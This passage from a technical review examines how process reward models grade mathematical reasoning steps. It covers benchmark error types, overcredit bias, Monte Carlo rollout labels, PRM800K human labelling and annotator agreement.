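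### Errors that step graders miss

Whichever convention developers choose, a grader still has to recognize a bad step. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, tested this by having GPT-4o insert particular kinds of error into correct solutions. The benchmark has 6,216 problems, and volunteers who checked a tenth of them approved over 92% of the edits. Its score combines performance on valid and invalid steps, and random guessing gets 50. These are the scores for people, for the best PRM in the study, and for a general-purpose model that shared the top score overall:

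| What the grader must notice | People | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Gemini 2.0 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unnecessary step | 80.2 | 50.4 | 68.5 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 58.8 | 63.8 |
| A missing condition or assumption | 81.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| A subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 71.2 | 65.7 |
| A contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| A rule that doesn't apply here | 81.3 | 72.2 | 71.0 |
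| A false statement | 84.8 | 73.7 | 72.9 |
| A false statement made confidently | 86.1 | 78.6 | 71.8 |

The PRM scored lowest on unnecessary steps, but this is its least worrying result. Such a step can be true and follow from the others, so a grader that checks validity should pass it. Missing conditions are a real weakness, because a step that omits one can look sound, as in the problem about distinct integers. Both models scored about 21 points below people on missing conditions.

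Many graders do badly because they pass almost every step. ReasonEval-7B correctly passed 95.5% of valid steps but caught only 21.2% of invalid ones. Best-of-N results can hide this weakness. Song and colleagues compared seven PRMs and found almost no correlation between their PRMBench scores and how well they picked right answers from eight candidates. Math-Shepherd's PRM had the lowest PRMBench score, 47.0, yet it picked right answers slightly more often than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 65.5. A strong correlation was unlikely because the seven were within 2.4 percentage points of each other at picking answers, but a developer who looked only at that test could not have told which graders catch bad steps.

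*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) splits the task in two to try to make it easier. Its PRM first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error and whether it is inconsistent with the problem or the earlier steps, then scores it. This raised the PRMBench score to 67.7. On missing conditions, the PRM scored 61.7, still about 20 points below people.

### Overcredit bias

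In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call the tendency to pass plausible but wrong steps "overcredit bias". They trace it partly to the valid steps inside failed solutions. In PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset behind many process reward models, 14.2% of solutions are entirely correct, but 73.1% of steps are correct. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, is calculated separately for each step, so a grader can do fairly well by leaning towards labelling steps as valid.

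The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The main baseline used by Agrawal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, passes 69.3% of the invalid steps in PRMBench. But Pala and colleagues report that it was trained on about 1.5 million automated annotations, so the imbalance in PRM800K can't be the direct cause. After Agrawal and colleagues trained it further on matched valid and invalid steps with the usual objective, it still passed 67.3% of the invalid steps. Graders also don't all lean the same way. GenPRM-7B, which they also list, rejects almost half of the valid steps.

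They also argue that passing a bad solution does more harm than rejecting a good one. Suppose a share p of a model's solutions is correct, and a grader passes a share α of the incorrect ones and rejects a share β of the correct ones. If best-of-N selection picks at random from the solutions that pass, the chance of getting a correct one approaches

p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

as N grows. With p = 0.2, α = 0.3 and β = 0, the limit is 45%, however many solutions the model writes. With α = 0 the limit is 100% for any β below 1, so false rejections only mean that the model has to write more solutions. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false rejections merely slow the search down, but their formula supports this only for a grader that never passes a bad solution. If α is 0.3, raising β from 0 to 0.5 lowers the limit from 45% to 29%.

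Their remedy, PRISM, trains the grader on pairs of possible next steps from the same prefix, one valid and one invalid. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(r_valid − r_invalid),

where r is the grader's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so training widens the gap without forcing either score towards 0 or 1. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the researchers took later steps from the same solution and used them as invalid next steps, on the grounds that they come too early. This brought the total to roughly 220,000. Training starts with the pairs that the grader already separates easily and moves on to harder ones, but it leaves out those that the grader ranks the wrong way round.

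It is debatable whether a borrowed step, one taken from later in the solution, counts as an error. In a solution to a quadratic equation, the final root is correct even if the model states it before the algebra that leads to it. A grader trained to reject such steps learns to judge order and completeness as well as validity.

On PRMBench, PRISM cut the share of invalid steps that the grader accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of valid steps that it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. The overall score rose from 65.5 to 68.0. An average PRMBench solution has about 11 valid steps and 2 invalid ones. If both mistakes matter equally, the change is a net loss, because PRISM catches roughly one more invalid step in every two solutions but rejects about one more valid step in each. On ProcessBench, which uses errors that models really made, its F1 barely changed on the grade-school and MATH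 problems and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench.

When Agrawal and colleagues used PRISM to choose between solutions, it consistently beat the baseline grader in both best-of-N selection and step-by-step search. They also used each grader's scores as the reward when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The model trained with PRISM solved 42.5% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, compared with 31.2% for the one trained with the baseline grader, though it did slightly worse on Olympiad problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the same 31.2% was a collapse from 71.1%, so PRISM apparently reduced the damage from training on step scores but didn't prevent it.

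## What does a Monte Carlo rollout label say about a step?

Developers train step graders on labelled steps, but paying people to label the steps is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to have a model finish a solution several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. The result is called a Monte Carlo rollout label ("Monte Carlo" means estimation by random sampling, and a rollout is one of the completions). This requires an answer key but no human readers, so developers can produce millions of labels.

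Each label estimates the value of a prefix, but developers usually treat it as evidence that the latest step is valid. This works if the model tends to succeed after valid steps and fail after invalid ones. The label is misleading when the model can't solve the problem even after valid steps, or when it reaches the right answer despite an error.

### Labelling every step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To label step i of a solution, their method works as follows:

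1. Keep the problem and steps 1 to i, and discard the rest of the solution.
2. Have a model, the completer, finish the solution K times. The completions differ because the model samples its text at random.
3. Compare each final answer with the answer key and count the matches, c.
4. Turn the count into a hard or a soft label:

hard label = 1 if c ≥ 1, and 0 if c = 0

soft label = c / K

If two of three completions are right, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.67. The last step already contains the final answer, so its label depends only on whether that answer is right.

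Wang and colleagues labelled roughly 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems in this way, using LLemma-7B, an open model for mathematics, to generate eight completions per step. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly for convenience, because a language model can learn those as a choice between two special tokens.

The completer continues from the whole prefix, so an error in step 2 can lower the label of a sound step 5. An early error also affects later steps under the prefix labels that Jia and colleagues use, but those labels never recover, whereas Monte Carlo labels can rise again once the model corrects the error. In the problem about the runners, the model corrects Briana's speed in step 9, and most completions from that point would probably succeed. Monte Carlo labels can therefore handle backtracking without special rules.

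### Searching for the first error

Labelling every step takes a lot of computation. A ten-step solution needs 80 completions at eight per step, as Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *SCAN*. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce the computation with OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first error.

OmegaPRM uses binary search to find the first error in a solution with a wrong answer. It samples eight completions from the midpoint. If at least one reaches the right answer, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. It keeps halving until one step remains. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a quarter of the completions succeed after step 4, half after step 6, and none after step 7, so the program labels step 7 as the first error after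 three checks. For a solution in M pieces, the number of checks grows with log M instead of M. With 16 pieces, that means 4 checks and 32 completions instead of 16 checks and 128 completions.

Luo and colleagues note that the search assumes there are no false positives or negatives. This is a strong assumption because each check determines where the program searches next. Suppose a solution has eight steps and the first error is in step 3, but one of the eight completions from step 4 recovers from it. The program then treats the first four steps as correct, searches for the error among the last four, and never returns to step 3.

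OmegaPRM also stores its completions in a tree, so a failed completion from one search can start another. It favours failed completions from prefixes with a high success rate, since these contain mistakes the model could have avoided. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step. They trained their PRM on a random 1.5 million of the 15 million.

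OmegaPRM accepts any run of consecutive tokens as a step, so a step can end partway through an equation. The prefix still has a value because a completer can finish the equation, even though a person couldn't judge whether half an equation is valid.

### Two kinds of wrong label

Let r be the probability that one completion from a given prefix reaches the right answer. This is the value of the prefix for the completer. All K completions fail with probability (1 − r)^K, so

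P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − r)^K.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, use the same formula to analyse labels for problems with images. It gives these chances of a positive label:

| Success rate of one completion (r) | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
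| 30% | 76% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

An invalid step gets a false positive label if at least one of eight completions recovers from it and reaches the correct answer. When the completer recovers in 10% of its attempts, this happens 57% of the time, and when it recovers in 30%, this happens 94% of the time. A valid step gets a false negative label if all eight completions fail. In a hard problem where only 10% of completions from a valid step succeed, this happens 43% of the time.

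A completer can recover from an error without noticing it. The error may not affect the answer, as when a model calculates 3.4 buses instead of 3.25 and still rounds up to 4. The completer may also guess. On a question with four answer choices, random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, so eight completions would give any step a positive label 90% of the time. Multiple-choice questions are common outside mathematics, which is a reason for caution there.

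Sampling more completions makes hard labels less likely to reject valid steps but more likely to accept invalid ones. With 64 completions, a step with a 10% success rate is almost always labeled positive, whether or not it is valid. A model that samples at random will occasionally reach the right answer from almost any prefix, so with enough completions nearly every hard label would be positive.

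Hard labels are heavily skewed towards positive in at least one large dataset. Li and colleagues studied 3.17 million steps with 16 completions each, and all 16 failed for only 3.57% of the steps. In PRM800K, by comparison, people judged 73.1% of the steps correct. The two datasets cover different problems and models, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the lenient rule.

Developers can require more than one success, but this increases the number of false negatives. Li and colleagues trained graders on labels that required at least one, two or three successes out of 16, and tested the graders against human labels. As the requirement rose, F1 fell from 65.1 to 64.3 to 63.0 for one base model and from 65.6 to 65.3 to 62.7 for another. The researchers suggest that the stricter rules mark too many steps in hard problems as wrong.

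The chance of a false negative also grows with the number of steps in a solution. Ding and colleagues found tree search hard to run in parallel, so they label the steps in order and stop at the first one from which every completion fails. Suppose a solution begins with ten valid steps and r is 30% after each. The chance of a false negative is 5.8% at any one step, but the chance of at least one in the ten is 45%.

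Errors in the answer key also cause false negatives, because correct completions count as failures. Ding and colleagues found that adding some sets of synthetic mathematics problems made their graders considerably worse. They suspect many of those problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers.

To avoid some of these errors, Luo and colleagues had their model attempt each question 32 times and dropped the questions it always or never solved. But a question the model solves 90% of the time still has a 97% chance of staying in the data, although the model may often recover from its errors on that question.

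### Steps with the same success rate

The number of successes, c, follows a binomial distribution that depends only on K and r. If a valid step and an invalid step have the same r, their labels have the same distribution, so sampling more completions cannot distinguish the steps.

The example below uses the fraction 16/64. Its success rates are invented, but they match the careless model described earlier, which succeeds 60% of the time after halving.

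| First step | Valid? | Success rate | Chance of a positive hard label (K = 8) | Average soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide top and bottom by 16 to get 1/4 | Yes | 98% | over 99% | 0.98 |
| Cancel the sixes to get 1/4 | No | 98% | over 99% | 0.98 |
| Halve both numbers to get 8/32 | Yes | 60% | over 99% | 0.60 |
| Subtract 16 from both to get 0/48 | No | 1% | 8% | 0.01 |

After either dividing by 16 or cancelling the sixes, the completer only has to report 1/4. A person reading the working can tell the two steps apart, but both get the same number of correct completions. Soft labels even rank cancelling the sixes above halving, and sampling more completions would only make this ranking more certain.

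The subtraction gets the right label only because this completer rarely rechecks its work. If the completer started again and succeeded in 30% of rollouts, the same invalid step would get a positive hard label 94% of the time.

Labels on problems with other fractions would show that this trick is unreliable, as would answer checks. But a shortcut that worked on nearly all the training problems would still get mostly positive labels.

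### How well the labels match human judgement

Wang and colleagues checked their method by labelling 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer and four completions per step, the method's hard labels matched the hand labels 86% of the time. Two older automatic methods, which look for matching steps in reference solutions, agreed with the hand labels between 61% and 76% of the time.

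The hard labels agreed less with human labels when Wang and colleagues used more than four completions. They attribute this to false positives, which is consistent with the formula. The soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of completions grew. In their discussion of limitations, they write that more completions improve label quality. Their measurements support this for the soft labels, but they trained their grader on the hard labels.

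The 86% figure is probably higher than is typical for Monte Carlo labels. GSM8K problems are easy, and the completer had trained on the same questions. A completer that had not seen them produced much worse labels. The sample is also small, so chance alone could move the figure by about five points either way.

Agreement was much lower on harder problems. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in part of PRM800K, which consists of solutions to competition problems. Accuracy was between 61.0% and 66.5% for all seven completers they tried from the Qwen2.5 family. On an even mix of valid and invalid steps, guessing would be right half the time. Larger completers weren't much better, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63.1%, less than either of the two mathematics models with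 1.5 billion. A large mismatch remained however many completions they sampled.

Xie and colleagues argue that the method has a basic flaw, because a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. They illustrate both kinds of error with scores from a PRM they trained on Monte Carlo labels. One problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly reaches 3 × 7 × 481 but then treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The PRM scored this step 88.9 out of 100. In another solution, a step correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23, but the PRM scored it only 40.3. These scores are indirect evidence about the labels, because they come from a trained grader.

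Ding and colleagues studied when each kind of error occurs. They used four small Llama and Qwen models as completers on the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, where experts had marked the first error. They generated eight completions per step, predicted that the error was at the first step from which every completion failed, and compared this prediction with the experts' mark. They also had each completer attempt each problem 16 times from the beginning, to measure how hard the problem was for that model.

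When a predicted error came too early, the problem was usually hard for the completer. It could not finish the solution even from a correct prefix, so a valid step was labeled as the error. For the stronger Qwen model, predictions that came too late were concentrated on easy problems, where it could correct the first error and failed only after several more errors. For the Llama model, late predictions were spread more evenly. On problems that the completers usually solved, a misplaced error was most often only a few steps from the true one.

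Of the labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 51.8% were noisy, as were 56.2% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. These rates look worse than the results from PRM800K at least partly because the standard is stricter. Ding and colleagues count a solution as clean only if the predicted error is in exactly the right place. If the true error is in step 6 and the prediction is step 7, the whole solution counts as noisy, whereas a count of individual steps would find only one mistake.

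A stronger completer doesn't necessarily produce better labels. Ding and colleagues point out that a very capable model may solve an easy problem from any prefix, even one with errors, while a weak model may fail on a hard problem from every prefix. Every step then gets the same label, positive in the first case and negative in the second, so the labels don't help locate the error. They conclude that labels are best when the completer's ability matches the problem's difficulty.

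The completers in all these tests date from 2023 and 2024. Newer reasoning models solve more problems and recheck more of their work, so they would probably produce fewer false negatives and more false positives.

### What more completions can fix

Soft labels avoid the rule that a single success is enough, but they still contain sampling noise. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, show that the soft label is an unbiased estimate of r, meaning that it is right on average, with variance

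r(1 − r) / K.

If r is 50%, eight completions give an estimate with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. Halving that deviation takes four times as many completions. Sun and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same completions has lower variance.

They conclude that the error in these labels comes from variance and not from bias. This is true if the aim is to estimate value. If the aim is to judge validity, there is a second source of error. Let z be 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one. The expected squared difference between the soft label and z is then

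r(1 − r) / K + (r − z)².

The first term is sampling noise, which shrinks as K grows. The second is the mismatch between value and validity, which doesn't depend on K. For the halving step above, with r = 0.60 and eight completions, the noise is 0.03 and the mismatch is 0.16. With 800 completions, the noise would fall to 0.0003 and the mismatch would still be 0.16. For the cancelled sixes, the noise is 0.002 with eight completions, but the mismatch is 0.96.

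Sun and colleagues reduce the noise without sampling more completions by combining the estimate for each step with the estimate for the next step. This works because the value of a prefix equals the average value of the prefixes one step later, if the same model writes the next step. In their simulation, eight completions with this method gave about the same variance as ten without it. In best-of-32 selection on MATH problems, a grader trained on the combined estimates picked the right answer 2.2 percentage points more often than one trained on the ordinary estimates.

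Tests disagree about whether graders should learn from soft or hard labels:

- Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels.
- Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference.
- Li and colleagues found that soft labels were worse for both of their base models, with F1 scores of 61.5 and 62.2 compared with 65.1 and 65.6 for hard labels.

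The last group's explanation is that a grader trained on soft labels learns to reproduce the sampling noise. But the cause of the disagreement is uncertain, because the tests used different problems, models and numbers of completions, and Luo and colleagues had removed the easiest and hardest questions.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* addresses the noise directly. Suppose 4 of 16 completions succeed. Ordinary training on soft labels treats 0.25 as the exact target, although another 16 completions from the same prefix could easily produce 2 successes or 6. The grader that Li and colleagues introduce there, BetaPRM, learns from the count instead. For each prefix it predicts a success rate, μ, and a concentration, κ, which is higher when the grader is more certain. Training makes the observed count as probable as possible under the formula

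P(c successes in K) = C(K, c) · B(c + μκ, K − c + (1 − μ)κ) / B(μκ, (1 − μ)κ),

where C(K, c) is the number of ways to choose c completions from K, and B is the beta function, a standard function in probability. If the observed count is far from what μ implies, a confident prediction incurs a larger penalty than an uncertain one.

In best-of-16 selection on problems with images, BetaPRM raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over an ordinary PRM, depending on the base model. Some of this gain may come from the selection rule, which also penalized solutions with many uncertain steps. A program that used the certainty estimates to stop sampling once one candidate was reliably ahead, and otherwise to resample from uncertain steps, used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than ordinary best-of-16 and was slightly more accurate.

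When Li and colleagues tested the same graders against human step labels, BetaPRM did about as well as the ordinary PRM, with changes in overall F1 ranging from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.2. This is roughly the result to expect from a method that reduces sampling noise but does not fix the mismatch. BetaPRM's certainty is also about value, so if all 16 completions succeed after the cancelled sixes, training pushes the grader towards a high score and high confidence in it.

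Rescaling the labels can't separate steps in the same problem that have the same success rate. Ding and colleagues divide each soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem. This raises the labels of valid steps in hard problems, but two such steps with equal success rates still get the same label on average.

Changing the completer can reduce the mismatch, but greater ability alone isn't enough. A perfect solver that rechecked everything would succeed from every prefix, so all of its labels would be positive. A better completer would be good at mathematics but never revise an earlier step, so it would succeed after nearly every valid step and fail after most invalid ones. Xie and colleagues approximate this by not counting completions that succeed only because they correct the step being labelled. Neither approach would catch the invalid cancellation of the sixes, because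 a completer can report 1/4 without correcting anything.

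## What do human step labels capture?

Human labels are the natural way to measure validity, because a person can judge a step by reading it. Researchers also use them to check graders trained on signals that cost less to collect. But researchers rarely ask annotators about validity alone. They may also ask whether a step is useful, whether it is easy to check, or whether the solution can still succeed after it. Even expert annotators disagree with each other.

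### The PRM800K instructions

The best-known human step labels are in PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. A single model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labellers gave each step one of three marks:

- **Neutral:** the step is correct and reasonable in context, and any computations in it are easy to verify.
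- **Positive:** the step meets the conditions for neutral and also makes progress towards the solution.
- **Negative:** anything else.

Step labels depend on how easily a step can be checked, as well as on whether it is valid. The statement "the first 50 primes add up to 5,117" is true, but it takes a while to check, so a labeller who followed the instructions literally would mark it negative. *VersaPRM* (2025), which describes a grader for several subjects, has a similar rule that a step is "BAD" if it takes extensive effort to verify. The rule is sensible because a labeller who can't check a step can only guess, but it means that a negative label doesn't always indicate an error.

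The neutral label let Lightman and colleagues put off deciding how to treat ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The decision made little difference in their main test, where accuracy stayed between 77.4% and 78.2% whether they counted neutral steps as good or bad, and whether they scored a solution by its lowest step score or by the product of its step scores. The neutral label is more useful for detecting redundant steps. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) uses PRM800K to train graders that look for redundant steps as well as invalid ones, and notes that data with only two labels is of limited use for this.

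Lightman and colleagues collected the labels in two phases. In the first, which supplied about 5% of the data, labellers rated several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow, and many of the alternatives were repetitive. In the second phase, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step, partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple. Both kinds of label show that a failed solution contains a mistake, and step labels also show where it is.

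Yang and colleagues tested a grader trained on these labels. It passed 96.3% of the valid steps, but only 64.0% of the steps it passed were valid. A grader trained on rollout labels did about the same, so human labelling itself is probably not the reason the grader passed so many invalid steps.

Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the correct final answer, which sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings. They didn't show a reference solution, to avoid biasing labellers towards one method. Before the second phase, each labeller had to mark 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. Further test questions, mixed in with the ordinary work, identified labellers whose labelling later got worse.

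### Solutions that fooled the grader

In the second phase, Lightman and colleagues looked for solutions on which their step grader and the answer check disagreed. They generated many solutions to each problem, ranked them with their best PRM so far, and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with a wrong final answer. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. They repeated this ten times, retraining the PRM between rounds. Labelling a random sample would have wasted much of the budget on obvious mistakes.

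One of the problems shows how convincing such a solution can be, since even the finished PRM missed the error. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The model correctly counted 30 possible outcomes, but it counted only five in which the contents match, one for each colour, and answered 1/6. After Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she moved and can return either, so there are ten such outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

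This selection gave PRM800K an unusual composition:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% |
| Steps labelled correct | 58.6% | 74.1% |

The second column is consistent, although it looks contradictory, because a solution with nine correct steps and an incorrect tenth still adds nine correct steps to the data without adding a correct solution.

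PRM800K has far fewer flawed successes than failed solutions. In the second phase, most solutions with right answers reached labellers because the researchers had added them by hand or the automatic check had misjudged the answer. A grader trained on the dataset therefore has to learn to recognize flawed successes mainly from errors in failed solutions. This may work for false calculations, which look the same whether or not the solution succeeds, but it is less likely to work for subtler flaws that don't change the answer.

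### Mistakes that can't be undone

Uesato and colleagues had used a different rule a year earlier. They showed annotators a grade-school problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. The researchers defined this as a step where "the information expressed is incorrect", or after which the model could not reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". They treated all earlier steps as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

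The first half of the rule concerns whether a step is valid, and the second half concerns whether the solution can still recover after it. A step can satisfy one half but not the other. Suppose ten pens cost $2.60 each, and a solution says that this is about $3 per pen. The statement is true, but if the solution continues with the rounded price, it will reach $30 instead of $26, and it can only correct this by going back to the original price. Judged by validity, the error comes later, when the solution presents $30 as the exact total. Under the second half of the rule, an annotator could reasonably blame the rounding, but another might pass it because the exact price is still in the problem.

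To apply the second half of the rule, annotators have to imagine how the solution might continue, much as a Monte Carlo rollout samples continuations. But annotators consider whether success is possible at all, not how likely a particular model is to succeed, and they ignore continuations that revise the step. The rule therefore resembles a hard label from an ideal completer that never revises earlier steps.

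The first half of the rule also has a gap. When a solution cancels the sixes in 16/64 and writes 1/4, the equation is correct and the right answer is still within reach. Most annotators would surely object to the cancelling, but a very literal reader could pass the step. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses a slightly changed version of the rule for its own annotators, which closes this gap by counting a step as wrong if "the reasoning" is incorrect.

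Since annotators marked only where the first major mistake was, the data doesn't show which half of the rule they applied. This probably makes little difference for grade-school problems, where a false step usually leads to a wrong answer. It matters more for problems where many solutions reach the right answer despite a false step.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that the literature has no formal definition of the correctness that annotators judge, and proposes two axioms: if every step is correct, the final answer is right, and if any step is incorrect, the final answer is wrong. It follows that a step is correct if at least one solution with a right answer contains it. The axioms simplify the mathematics, but they rule out by definition any solution that reaches the right answer through an incorrect step. Cancelling the sixes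 in 16/64 would count as a correct step, because a solution that contains it ends in the right answer, 1/4.

### What step labels add

PRM800K became influential because a PRM trained on it picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. Uesato and colleagues had found that step and outcome labels gave similar final-answer accuracy on grade-school problems, so the PRM800K result was early evidence that step labels could do better. The figure is now mainly of historical interest. Pandit and colleagues note that by 2025 GPT-5 Pro scored over 96.5% on the 2024 AIME, a harder test.

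The PRM also beat an ORM, by 72.9% to 63.8%, on 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics competition papers. But neither comparison was fair, because the ORM was trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the PRM was trained on solutions chosen for being convincing.

Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with smaller models, which had used about 200 times less computation in pretraining. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM supplied the labels. The researchers sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a small model, labelled the same solutions in three ways, and trained a small grader on each set of labels:

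| Source of the labels | What the small grader learns from | Mark for a flawed success | Is the error located? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large PRM, step by step | A mark for each step, up to the first error | Wrong | Yes |
| Large PRM, whole solution | One mark, right only if every step passes | Wrong | No |
| Answer check | One mark, right if the answer matches | Right | No |

The marks for flawed successes assume that the large PRM notices the flaw.

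The second set of labels separates two possible advantages of step labels. Like the third set, it gives each solution one mark, but it doesn't reward bad reasoning that the large PRM can detect. The difference between graders trained on these two sets therefore reflects the harm done by flawed successes. The large PRM produced both the first and second sets, so the difference between graders trained on those reflects the benefit of knowing where the error is.

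Both differences were substantial. When the graders picked the best of 500 solutions, the one trained on step labels did best at every amount of training data. The one trained on the large PRM's whole-solution marks came second, noticeably ahead of the one trained on answer checks. Flawed successes therefore seem to damage an ORM, but removing them doesn't make up for the lack of step labels. Lightman and colleagues consider the grader trained on whole-solution marks the fairer baseline for subjects in which flawed successes are rarer than in MATH.

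The second comparison has limitations. The large PRM also passes some solutions with wrong answers, which the answer check would reject. That should have hurt the second grader, so it can't explain the lead. But another model's verdicts may be easier for a small model to imitate, because they follow consistent patterns. The experiment also measured only whether final answers were right, so it doesn't show whether the solutions that the graders picked had valid steps.

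Lightman and colleagues used the same set-up to test their decision to label convincing failures. They chose 80% of the training solutions from convincing solutions with wrong answers and the rest from the most convincing solutions that remained. They estimate that this made the labels 2.6 times as efficient as labelling at random.

### How often annotators agree

The most detailed figures on agreement come from ProcessBench, where the annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and had passed an examination. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three of them, who looked for the earliest error. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three people gave the same result. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. This table gives the share of solutions on which the first three annotators agreed:

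| Problem set | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These percentages cover only the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, so they overstate agreement. If the overall discard rate of about 30% also applied to the Omni-MATH solutions with errors, the first three experts agreed on about a third of those solutions.

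Part of the difference between the columns comes from the task. To agree on a flawed solution, annotators must all choose the same step, whereas there is only one way to say that a solution has no error. Yeadon and colleagues measured the two kinds of agreement separately in a pilot with six annotators and 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether there was an error 85.9% of the time, but on the exact step only 43.4% of the time. Agreement on the step rose to 64.3% if adjacent steps counted as a match. In the main study, the researchers compared physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two language models. For 79.3% of solutions, the two sources agreed on whether there was an error. When both named a step, it was the same one 51.4% of the time.

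Flawed successes are particularly hard to agree on. For their training data, which came from hard problems and included many wrong answers, Uesato and colleagues report 92% agreement on the first major mistake. For solutions with right answers, two annotators agreed on whether the working was sound 87% of the time. This sounds almost as good, but most of these solutions were sound, so two people who approved nearly everything would usually agree. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

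κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.915 for the training data but only 0.34 for the right-answer solutions, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement on those solutions. Uesato and colleagues explain that wrong-answer solutions often have one clear mistake, while flaws in right-answer solutions can be more subtle.

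Disagreement between the annotators affects the error rates measured for models. For the model with the fewest flawed successes, at least one annotator found an error in 6.8% of the solutions with right answers, but the two annotators never objected to the same solution. The published error rate of 3.4% is the average of 6.8% and zero. Some objections were trivial. The researchers printed a random sample of five flagged solutions and considered one of them correct, since the annotator had objected to a blank line.

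The problem persists with more expert graders. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes five experts who scored whole proofs from 0 to 7. Two of them independently graded more than 40% of the proofs. Even with a marking scheme for each problem, they sometimes disagreed on partly correct proofs because the wording was ambiguous or the score was a matter of judgement. They discussed these cases until they agreed on a single score, but this didn't make the proofs less ambiguous.

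Different conventions can also make a grader look worse than it is. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a grader to flag the first unjustified step, using labels based on Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. ProcessBench is more lenient about missing justifications. As training continued, the grader flagged a step too early in 158 ProcessBench solutions, then 236, then 379. The researchers think the difference in conventions explains most of their gap on ProcessBench, but they haven't tested this. The last increase came within 50 training updates, so the grader may also have become too strict even by the standard it was trained on.

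### Knowing the answer in advance

Annotators usually know the correct answer before they judge the steps. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators reference solutions because even doctoral students in mathematics worked more slowly and less accurately when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. Pandit and colleagues also provided reference solutions, but reminded annotators that other approaches could be valid.

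Knowing the correct answer could distort an annotator's labels. An annotator who sees that a solution's answer is wrong knows the solution contains an error and will keep looking for it, while one who sees that the answer is right may read less critically and miss a flaw. Human labels would then tend to agree with the outcome, although they are meant to be a separate judgement.

Yeadon and colleagues tested this by asking eight language models to find errors in the same physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. Providing the correct answer raised the share of flawed solutions that the models flagged by 30 percentage points when the solution's final answer was wrong. When the final answer was right, the share fell by 8 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. With the correct answer, the models also tended to place errors later in the solution, as if they were working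 backwards from the conclusion.

The researchers then gave seven of the models wrong reference answers. When they presented a flawed solution's own answer as correct, the share of flawed solutions the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 55% of the cases where a model had previously found the exact error, it now passed the solution. For sound solutions, a wrong reference answer raised the share flagged by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model blamed a step in the middle of the working.

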